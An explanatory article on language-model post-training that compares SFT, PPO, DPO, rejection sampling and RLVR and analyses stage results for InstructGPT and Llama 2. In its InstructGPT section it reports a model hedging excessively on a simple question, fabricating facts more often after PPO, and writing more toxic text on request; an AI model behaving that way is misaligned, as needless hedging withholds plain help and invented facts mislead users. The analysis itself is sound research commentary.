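# What reinforcement learning stages add to language models after training on demonstrations

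## The training stages and what a stage comparison shows

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train it in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they fit the network to a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model can continue a document but often fails to do what a user asks, because it was trained to predict text rather than to follow instructions. Post-training covers all later training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations, from people or a stronger model. Later stages train the model on judgements about answers, either which of two answers a judge preferred or whether an answer passed a check.

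OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it made by training GPT-3 with SFT and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, ran three stages in a row on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and published the weights after each one. When developers claim that a later stage added something, they usually base the claim on a comparison of models saved after different stages. To judge the claim, readers need to know what each stage trains on and which two models were compared.

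### Learning from demonstrations

One small prompt will do for all the methods: "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?" A demonstration might be "Twelve pens cost £8." Write x for the prompt, y for the demonstration and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to y after x. For one demonstration the loss, which training tries to make small, is

SFT loss = − log π(y | x)

and Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, take its average over the whole set. In words: make the demonstration more probable. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. Suppose that the answer has four tokens ("Twelve", "pens", "cost", "£8") and that the model gives them 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. The product is 0.144 and the loss 1.94. If training raises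 the last probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 1.24.

The formula treats "£8" like any other token, although it is the only token that depends on the arithmetic. The formula also contains no answer except the demonstration, so a correct answer in different words, such as "They come to £8", earns no more credit than "They come to £9". What a model can learn from SFT therefore depends on where the demonstrations came from. Li and Liu stress that the same loss applies to human answers, a stronger model's solutions, or solutions found by a long search.

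### Learning from comparisons

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Let a judge prefer y⁺, "Twelve pens cost £8, as they make four lots of three", to y⁻, a bare "£8". Both are correct. A reward model turns many such choices into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number r(x, y), and its loss on one pair is

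reward-model loss = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ, the logistic function, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The difference in scores thus becomes a probability that the judge prefers y⁺, and training makes the judge's actual choices as probable as it can. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5 the probability is 0.73. Only the difference matters, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself.

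In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used the reward model to train the language model itself with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model samples an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and PPO raises or lowers the probability of the sampled tokens according to that score. To keep the steps small, PPO gives no additional benefit in an update for moving a token's probability further in the same direction once it has moved a set fraction from its value at sampling time (20 per cent in Tülu 3).

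PPO does not maximise the bare score. Writing π₀ for the starting model, normally the SFT checkpoint (a checkpoint is the saved weights at one point in training), the objective is

average of r(x, y) over answers sampled from π − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The second term is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over those same answers of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), and β sets how much each unit of divergence subtracts from the score. The objective therefore favors answers that score well and penalizes departures from the starting model. If the SFT checkpoint wrote the fuller pen answer with probability 0.02 and the model now writes it with probability 0.16, the ratio is 8 and its logarithm is 2.08. At β = 0.1, a score of 2 shrinks to 1.79. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is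 accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, and the solution helps in reading stage results:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best model under the objective is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the starting model writes "£8" with probability 0.30 and the fuller answer with probability 0.02. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of only 0.27 for the fuller answer makes the two equally likely. Li and Liu conclude that a sudden jump on a benchmark can come from answers that the model could already write, though rarely. This does not extend to answers that the starting model practically never writes, because PPO cannot reinforce answers it never samples.

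Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a reward model and without sampling. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above so that the reward stands alone: it equals β times the logarithm of π / π₀, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives

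DPO loss = − log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The DPO loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. At the start of training, the ratio of each answer's probability to its probability under the starting model is 1, and the loss is 0.693. In another invented case, if the fuller pen answer rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and the rejected answer falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the loss drops to 0.626 at β = 0.1. It would drop to the same value if the preferred answer fell to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.00625. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explaining that because the loss depends only on the margin, both probabilities can fall, and the freed probability goes to answers that are in the data as neither preferred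 nor rejected.

Rejection sampling is simpler than either. The developer samples several answers to the pen prompt, uses the reward model only to pick the highest-scoring one, and fine-tunes the language model on that answer with the ordinary SFT loss.

### Learning from checked answers

A program can grade answers to the pen prompt without anyone comparing them, by extracting the final number and testing whether it is 8. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the KL-penalised objective but replaces the reward model with this kind of program. Tülu 3 used PPO and gave a correct answer a reward of 10 and any other answer 0. Under this scheme, the short and full pen answers get the same reward, as does a correct number at the end of muddled working. RLVR suits mathematics and instructions such as "use exactly three paragraphs", where code can count the paragraphs, but no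 such program exists for judging whether a short story is good.

### What the dispute is about, and which stages are reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about how much the later stages contribute. Some think good demonstrations supply most of the benefit of post-training, and that later stages mainly make a model's better answers more frequent. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several results from 2025 that support this view, including studies in which SFT widened the range of solutions a model tries and reinforcement learning narrowed it. Others think later stages add what imitation cannot. The same survey covers evidence that SFT can hurt performance on problems unlike the training data, and that reinforcement learning afterwards repairs part of the damage and sometimes yields solutions absent from the base model.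 In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is also easier than writing an ideal demonstration, so a reward may lead to strategies that nobody demonstrated. Li and Liu accept this argument but consider a comparison between "SFT" and "RL" ill-defined until someone states the source of the demonstrations. That seems right, and it limits how far a result on either side carries over to another pipeline. Most developers now use both methods. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of applications from 2023 to 2025, finds a rapid shift towards pipelines that combine them.

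Not everyone counts the same stages as reinforcement learning. PPO and RLVR clearly qualify, since both update the model using rewards for answers it generates. DPO is harder to classify because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues offered it as a way to avoid reinforcement learning, and Lambert and colleagues classify it as "direct alignment", separate from the reinforcement learning algorithms. But DPO has the same objective as PPO, and people often call a DPO stage RLHF, so a "gain from RL" may come from DPO.

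| Stage | Training signal | Source of the answers | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | People or a stronger model | No |
| PPO on a reward model | Reward model's score | The model in training | Yes |
| DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Any model, before training starts | Only in a loose sense |
| Rejection sampling | Reward model's pick among several answers | The latest checkpoint | Borderline: a reward picks the data, the SFT loss does the training |
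| RLVR | A program's verdict | The model in training | Yes |

The third column may matter more than the last. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), another survey, proposes sorting all of post-training by where the answers come from. On-policy data come from the model being trained, and off-policy data come from people or other models. DPO can use either kind of data or a mix. The Tülu 3 pairs, for instance, mixed answers from the SFT checkpoint with answers from other models.

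### Successive checkpoints and leave-one-out tests

A stage ablation compares a model trained with a particular stage to one trained without it. A strict ablation leaves out the stage and trains every later stage again. Most published ablations use much less compute because the developers save a checkpoint at the end of each stage, run the same benchmarks on all of them, and credit each stage with the difference in scores from the previous checkpoint.

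The two procedures can give quite different answers. Suppose a model scores 60 after SFT, 65 after a preference stage (any stage that trains on comparisons) and 66 after RLVR. Between successive checkpoints, the preference stage adds 5 points and RLVR adds 1. Now suppose that running RLVR directly on the SFT checkpoint gives 65. Leaving out the preference stage then lowers the final score by 1 point, and RLVR adds 5. Both sets of numbers are valid. The difference between neighbouring checkpoints measures what a stage added to the particular model it started from, which is useful to a developer deciding whether to run one more stage. That difference does not show that the stage was necessary, let alone that more or better demonstrations would not have brought the same gain.

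Leave-one-out tests are rare, but Lambert and colleagues came close to one in 2024. They ran RLVR on grade-school mathematics problems twice, once from a DPO checkpoint and once from the weaker SFT checkpoint it was trained from. Both runs could reach the same reward on the training problems, but the run from SFT drifted further from its starting model to do so. The stronger start usually gave better scores on the test problems. In this one domain, with development models, the preference stage wasn't needed to learn the training problems but helped somewhat on the test problems.

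### Questions to put to a stage comparison

Most of the evidence comes from comparing successive checkpoints, so its value depends on details that a headline figure leaves out. Five questions cover most of these details.

1. Did the developers train the supervised baseline as well as they could? A weak baseline flatters whatever comes next. In Tülu 3 the average score was still rising when the SFT data reached its full size, and Lambert and colleagues stopped there because they had allocated other prompts to the preference stage. More SFT might have captured part of the later gain. Ouyang and colleagues took more trouble on this point: they chose their SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score, the quantity that PPO would then push up. Li and Liu ask for a stricter baseline still, namely SFT on answers that a reward model or a checking program has already selected. If that matches reinforcement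 learning, the selection was doing the work.

2. What new prompts, labels and compute came with the stage? InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and its comparisons 33,000. The smallest Tülu 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, met some 271,000 preference pairs after SFT, with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o. By simple multiplication its final SFT run took 192 GPU-hours, the DPO run 80 and the full RLVR run 520. A stage that brings a strong new judge, or nearly three times the compute, differs from SFT in more than its loss function.

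3. Who judged the result? Many stage results are win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. If the judges also supplied the training labels, a high win rate may show only that the model has learned their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this with a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. Even careful judges differ: their training labelers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

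4. How did the developers choose the checkpoint? A long run yields many checkpoints, and the best of many noisy scores is too high on average. Lambert and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps of RLVR and kept the checkpoint with the best overall results on MATH and IFEval, tests of competition mathematics and of explicit instructions. RLVR had trained on those same two skills. They also held back a set of benchmarks whose scores they did not look at during development, and gains on such tests deserve more trust.

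5. How large is the run-to-run noise? Repeating a training run with another random seed, which changes such things as the order of the data, gives a somewhat different model. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with five seeds at 8 billion parameters and got averages from 59.8 to 60.1. At 70 billion, three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A one-point gain is thus well outside the spread for the small model and less than half of it for the large one. The comparison is rough, because neighbouring checkpoints share a single SFT run and part of its luck cancels out. What a reader would really want is the spread from repeating the later stage itself.

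## Measuring the gain by human preference: InstructGPT

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues asked people which models' answers they preferred, and they included the SFT model in those tests. But their best-known results compare the finished InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, which had gone through neither SFT nor reinforcement learning, so they show the combined effect of both stages. InstructGPT's gain over the SFT model is smaller, and on one important measure InstructGPT does worse.

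### How OpenAI trained and tested the models

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write demonstrations, rank model answers and judge the finished models. The prompts came from these contractors and from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page where they could try an earlier version of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations. The training followed the order Stiennon and colleagues had used for summarisation in 2020.

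For SFT, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on demonstrations for 12,725 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model had far more comparisons than prompts to learn from. They used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three sizes. In the PPO stage, they sampled 256,000 answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, roughly eight per prompt, without needing new human labels.

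The researchers ran two versions of PPO. One used only the reward and the KL penalty. The other, PPO-ptx, also trained the model on text from GPT-3's pretraining data. "InstructGPT" normally means the PPO-ptx models. The models that customers could use relied on the same human feedback but a somewhat different training method, according to the post that announced them, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

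The main test used prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labelers compared each model's answer with that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They also rated answers from 1 to 7 and marked faults, such as a made-up fact or an ignored constraint.

### The win rate over the SFT model

Labelers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the same-sized GPT-3 85 ± 3 per cent of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 ± 4 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, which put worked examples of instruction-following before the user's request. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best examples. In the paper's most striking result, which is also a comparison with GPT-3, people preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

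The introduction of the 2022 preprint reports a win rate of 73.4 ± 2 per cent "vs. our baseline" for the later stage, and the methods section identifies the baseline as the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues left the number out of the main text of the conference version, which may be why people quote it less often. Both versions rank the models in the same order, from least to most preferred: GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, SFT and PPO. Adding the pretraining updates to PPO made little difference to labelers' preferences.

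In this experiment, subtracting one win rate from another does not reliably measure the contribution of SFT, even after the rates are converted to scores with the logistic rule that the reward model uses. On that rule, InstructGPT's 73.4 per cent win rate against the SFT model gives it a score about 1.0 higher. The researchers also trained the largest GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of academic language tasks with instructions. The FLAN model won 29.8 per cent of its comparisons with the SFT baseline, which puts its score about 0.9 below the baseline's. The gap of 1.9 predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87 per cent of the time, but in a direct comparison it won 78 ± 4 per cent. The headline figures are similarly inconsistent, since InstructGPT's margin over few-shot GPT-3 is no larger than its margin over SFT, although the SFT model ranked above few-shot GPT-3. So it is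 best to treat 73.4 per cent as one direct comparison, without trying to work out each stage's share of the 85.

### What changed after SFT

A preference doesn't show which capability improved. OpenAI's announcement post helps identify it by listing results for the SFT models beside those for the other two, combined across model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT | Change after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
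| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% | Slightly better |
| Made-up facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% | Worse |
| TruthfulQA score | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 | Better |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 | About the same |

The first row concerns whether an answer used language suitable for a customer assistant. SFT accounts for 6.9 points of the 9.1-point improvement and the later stage for the other 2.2.

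The second row is the most surprising. It covers closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, in 21 per cent of cases against 41. But SFT alone had already brought the rate below 8 per cent, and after PPO it more than doubled. (The post gives 17.2 per cent for InstructGPT where the paper gives 21. Either way InstructGPT did much worse than SFT.)

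Two features of the data may help to explain this. The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts that labelers had written, so a model that imitates them has little room to add anything false. And when labelers ranked answers for the reward model, their instructions put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, so a fuller answer with an unsupported detail could have ranked above a bare but accurate one. The paper tests neither explanation. It does report that only about 12 per cent of the test prompts were closed-domain tasks, so overall preference could still rise despite losses on those tasks.

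The later stage clearly helped on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which invite the model to repeat a common misconception. Answers are scored on whether they are true and whether they are informative. In OpenAI's table, SFT did no better than GPT-3, while InstructGPT scored twice as high. More detailed results are available for the 175-billion-parameter models, using a question-and-answer prompt and an automatic grader. The SFT model answered truthfully 51.5 per cent of the time, but only 27.1 per cent of its answers were both truthful and informative. For the plain PPO model, the figures were 75.5 and 75.2 per cent. About half of the 48-point gain on the combined measure came from answering truthfully more often, and the rest came from making nearly all the truthful answers informative.

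However, those automatic scores overstated the gains of the PPO models. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the creators of TruthfulQA, pointed this out, and Ouyang and colleagues thank them in the acknowledgements. When humans graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was "small but significant", and the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues changed the preprint's claim that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" to "more often" in the conference version.

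Toxicity depended on the instruction in the prompt. The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and scored the continuations for toxicity with an automatic tool. With an instruction to be respectful, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model scored 0.199 and PPO-ptx 0.196, against 0.233 for GPT-3, so reinforcement learning added almost nothing. With no instruction, SFT scored 0.211, while PPO-ptx scored 0.234, no better than GPT-3's 0.231. With an instruction to write biased and offensive text, PPO-ptx rose to 0.400, while SFT scored 0.256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive. Human raters also found the SFT model the least toxic, but they liked its continuations least, and the researchers suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate text.

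The later stage brought no gain over GPT-3 on bias. The researchers measured how evenly each model divided its probability between two versions of a sentence, for example one with a male and one with a female mechanic. An even split scores 1. On the gender test without any added instruction, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.735, SFT 0.503, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. SFT made the model more certain of one version, and PPO-ptx returned it to GPT-3's level. Plain PPO recovered only about half of the drop, so the pretraining text used in PPO-ptx probably contributed to the recovery.

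InstructGPT was also better than GPT-3 at attempting the task users asked for and at obeying explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. A chart in the paper includes the SFT models, but the text does not compare PPO with SFT on either measure, so these are best treated as gains from the two stages together. The same applies to the examples in which InstructGPT writes a story in French or explains a piece of code, both rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues took these examples as a sign that the model had learned to follow instructions in general, but they picked the prompts by hand and compared the answers only with GPT-3's.

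One fault, excessive hedging, probably did come from the preference data. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed several possibilities. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and suspected that the reward model had learned to give hedged answers higher scores in general.

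### The alignment tax

The preference stage also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, a kind of loss Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table gives their results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some counting or arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. F1 and BLEU measure how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer.

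| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain PPO scored about 14 points lower than SFT on SQuAD, and about 8 points lower on both DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the loss came from SFT, and PPO recovered a little of it. SFT caused more of the loss when the prompts contained no worked examples; on DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, SFT 15.8 and PPO 13.1. Some of these losses may come from the form of the answers, since a full sentence containing the right answer overlaps less with a two-word reference than the two words alone. That explanation works less well for HellaSwag, where the model only has to choose among given continuations.

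PPO-ptx was the researchers' remedy. It adds one term to the PPO objective from the previous section:

PPO-ptx objective = PPO objective + γ · average of log π(d) over pretraining documents d

The new term rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary text, as pretraining did, and γ sets its weight. The researchers used γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every answer that PPO sampled. With worked examples in the prompt, this fully restored the SQuAD score and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Translation recovered about three-quarters of what PPO had lost relative to GPT-3, and DROP recovered a similar share. Scores recovered less without worked examples, with SQuAD reaching 59.9 against GPT-3's 64.3 and DROP reaching only 15.2.

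Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which likewise holds the model near its starting point. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference model. SQuAD and DROP scores still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty acts only on answers to the training prompts, which may be why it protects other skills poorly. With PPO-ptx, the 1.3-billion-parameter model at first scored above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuAD, but it fell slightly below when the researchers doubled the length of training.

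For these reasons, the benchmark columns are hard to use for judging reinforcement learning. PPO-ptx beats SFT on three of the four tasks in the table, but plain PPO beats SFT only on HellaSwag. The SFT baseline was trained without the pretraining text that was mixed into PPO-ptx training, so the advantage of PPO-ptx on SQuAD and translation reflects that text more than it reflects human preferences.

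### Whether the later stage earned its win rate

Careless training of the SFT model does not explain the 73.4 per cent. The researchers tried several learning rates and numbers of passes through the demonstrations, and settled on 16 passes. The usual test, loss on held-out demonstrations, showed overfitting after the first pass, but they continued because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving.

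PPO started from a different SFT model than this baseline, one that had made only two passes through the demonstrations, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in. The 73.4 per cent therefore compares two branches of training rather than checkpoints before and after PPO. The different starting point probably works against PPO, if anything, since labelers had preferred SFT models trained for more passes. The researchers also tried other starting models and found that PPO's results changed little. The way they chose the final models slightly favored PPO, because they picked PPO settings by human ratings, which are closer to the final test, and the SFT model by the reward model's score.

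PPO used more compute than SFT, but the SFT model probably couldn't have gained much from the extra. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), and the largest PPO-ptx model took 60, about twelve times as much. The pretraining updates roughly doubled the training time, so plain PPO may have needed about six times the compute of SFT. But the SFT model had already made 16 passes over the same 12,725 examples, after a search over the number of passes, so further repetition would have added little. Both figures are also tiny next to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days of GPT-3's pretraining. For this reason, OpenAI's post suggests that the procedure mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

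The difference in data is much harder to dismiss, because PPO's training prompts resembled the test prompts and most of SFT's did not. Labelers wrote 89 per cent of the SFT prompts, and the researchers made many of those by recombining examples under the same instruction. Customers wrote 80 per cent of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO and the test. The median prompt was 283 tokens long for SFT, 62 for PPO and 49 for the test.

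The paper's own comparisons show how much such a mismatch can hurt a model's preference results. The FLAN model had about a million training examples, nearly 80 times as many as the SFT baseline, but lost to that baseline about 70 per cent of the time. A model trained on T0, a similar public collection, lost 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the tasks, because classification and question answering, which suit academic benchmarks, made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. If the choice of prompts can matter that much between two SFT models, it could also explain a good part of the gap between SFT and PPO.

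One test weighs against this. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, which read less like instructions. The results were broadly the same, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. So the gain extended beyond the kind of prompt used in PPO training. But these prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, and the SFT models had been trained on few customer prompts of any kind.

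The researchers did not try having labelers write more demonstrations instead of ranking answers. Labelers read and ranked at least 130,000 answers for the reward model, and in the same hours they might have written many thousands of demonstrations on customer prompts. The researchers also did not try simply training the model to imitate the highest-ranked answers, although they mention a method of this kind as future work. Rankings and PPO together produced answers that these labelers preferred to those of a carefully tuned SFT model trained on fewer and less suitable prompts. The experiment leaves open whether PPO was a better use of the labelers' time than more demonstrations.

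Labelers from the same team supplied the rankings and judged the final models, so PPO might have trained the models to suit those labelers' personal tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with new labelers from the same contracting firms, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They ranked the models in much the same way. The researchers also split the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those of the unseen group 69.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the reward models kept nearly nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing when tested on unseen labelers.

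That is good evidence that the gain did not depend on a few individuals' tastes, but weaker evidence about what users want. Neither group of labelers could see why a customer had written a prompt, and a taste that most people share, such as a liking for longer answers, would pass both checks. InstructGPT also won under criteria that differed slightly, and usefully, from those it was trained on. The final evaluation's instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first, while the rankings for the reward model had put helpfulness first.

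Not every preference stage produces a large gain after SFT. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a baseline with a model trained on curated demonstrations and another trained on the same kind of demonstrations followed by DPO. SFT alone beat the baseline in 51.3 per cent of comparisons and lost in 14.4 per cent, and the rest were ties or failures by both models. When compared directly with SFT alone, the DPO model won 28.0 per cent of comparisons, a lead too small to be statistically conclusive. On some prompts, DPO seems to have introduced failures that the SFT model did not have. The method and data differed from InstructGPT's, so these results do not overturn the 2022 result. But anyone who cites InstructGPT as proof that preference training beats imitation would need to explain why the second stage added so much less here.

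## Comparing model samples with human demonstrations: Llama 2

The InstructGPT experiment left open whether labelers should have spent their hours writing more demonstrations instead of ranking answers. Meta faced the same choice when it built the chat version of Llama 2, and it chose comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that the SFT model's answers, before any reinforcement learning, already compared well with those of the people who had written its training data. Later in the paper they make a much stronger claim, that language models now write better than human annotators because of RLHF, but they support it largely with other people's studies of ChatGPT.

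### Parity after imitation alone

Touvron and colleagues started SFT with public collections of prompts and answers. Many of these lacked the variety and quality that a chat model needs, so the researchers set aside millions of examples and paid annotators to write new prompts and answers. Results improved notably with far less data. They stopped collecting after 27,540 demonstrations, a little over twice as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

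"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" checked the quality of its demonstration data by manually comparing 180 human answers, each with a sample from the SFT model. The researchers were surprised to find the samples "often competitive" with the handwritten answers, and they moved most of the annotation effort to preference comparisons.

This is evidence about imitation, since the model had not yet gone through RLHF, and it is weak. Touvron and colleagues describe the check in a few lines, with no tally of wins and losses. They don't say whether the people comparing the answers knew which were the model's, or whether the model had trained on those 180 prompts. If it had, it might have memorized parts of the human answers it was compared with. Even a careful blind test of this size would be imprecise. With a true win rate of 50 per cent, 180 comparisons leave a margin of error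 of about plus or minus 7 points. That was good enough for deciding what data to buy next, but it cannot distinguish a model that equals its annotators from one that is slightly worse.

Something similar happened with safety. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, together with safe replies. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the model had learned through imitation alone to write safe replies that were often more detailed than the average annotator's, though more detail is not always better. The team then switched entirely to RLHF for safety.

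### The stronger claim and the studies cited for it

Many of the Llama 2 researchers began the project preferring demonstrations, which give the model something to learn from at every token, and thought reinforcement learning was unstable. By the end, they considered reinforcement learning highly effective, especially for its cost, and they give their reasons in the paper's discussion section.

Annotators differ widely in how well they write, and SFT teaches the model to imitate all of them, including the careless ones. The skill of the best annotators also limits what the model can learn. According to Touvron and colleagues, people arguably disagree less when they compare two answers than when they write their own, and they can recognize when an answer is better than any they could have written. The model sometimes produces such answers during the comparison rounds, and a reward model can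 learn to favor them. The researchers therefore "posit" that the superior writing of language models, which surpass human annotators at certain tasks, is "fundamentally driven by RLHF".

The Llama 2 paper cites two studies of ChatGPT in support, both from early 2023. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and crowd-workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same 6,183 tweets and news articles to classify, for instance as relevant or irrelevant to the moderation of social media. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average. Accuracy here meant agreement with labels from trained research assistants, so the test could not have shown ChatGPT beating the research assistants. ChatGPT was also more consistent than either group, though a model that repeats its own mistakes would also score well on consistency.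 Two runs at its default setting gave the same label 91 per cent of the time, while two research assistants agreed 79 per cent of the time and two crowd-workers 56 per cent.

The other study does involve writing, but only single sentences. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, asked ChatGPT to say whether a tweet was implicitly hateful and to explain why in one sentence. Crowd-workers then rated explanations of 100 tweets for clarity and informativeness on seven-point scales. ChatGPT's explanations scored 5.39 for clarity and the human-written ones 4.68, but there was no significant difference in informativeness. The human texts came from an existing dataset in which annotators had noted what each tweet implied. One of them reads, in full, "non-white people are enemies". A complete explanatory sentence is likely to seem clearer than a note like this.

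Neither study compares ChatGPT with a version trained with SFT but not RLHF, so neither can show which stage was responsible. There is some evidence against RLHF as the cause. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes follow-up work by Alizadeh and others on five labelling tasks, in which ChatGPT did best but open models such as FLAN came close and also outperformed the crowd-workers. FLAN models learn from supervised examples without RLHF, so a model evidently doesn't need RLHF to beat crowd-workers at labelling.

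### What Meta's later versions gained

For the stage after training on demonstrations, Meta's annotators supplied 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. Meta used the comparisons to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used these to make five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It collected new comparisons in weekly batches and always included answers from recent versions, to keep the reward models' scores accurate.

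Up to V4, Llama 2's RLHF used only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on whichever of its own samples the reward model scores highest. Later versions added PPO on top of the rejection-sampling checkpoint. Most of what the paper calls RLHF was therefore SFT on the model's own selected answers, so it is hard to treat the Llama 2 results as a comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning. Li and Liu's demand that such comparisons state the source of the demonstrations is especially relevant here.

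Meta used rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model, then trained the smaller models on the answers selected from it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this part of "RLHF" was therefore imitation of a much stronger model. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this distillation for later study, so gains in the small Llama 2-Chat models could come as much from imitating the larger model as from human preferences.

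Meta's researchers tracked progress by comparing each version of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. With Meta's own reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat won more than half the comparisons for both safety and helpfulness after V3. These judges were not neutral, because Llama 2-Chat had been trained to raise their scores, so the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as judge. The advantage shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60 per cent of the comparisons.

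The results were closer when humans judged the answers. Three raters compared the answers to each of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. The largest Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on 36 per cent of the prompts, tied on 31.5 per cent and lost on 32.5 per cent, so it won about 53 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, so this near-tie is not evidence about programming or mathematics. In longer conversations, the raters judged only the last answer.

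All these figures compare the model with ChatGPT, not with the annotators it had supposedly surpassed. They suggest that successive rounds improved the model's answers, but how much each round contributed depends on which automatic judge one trusts.

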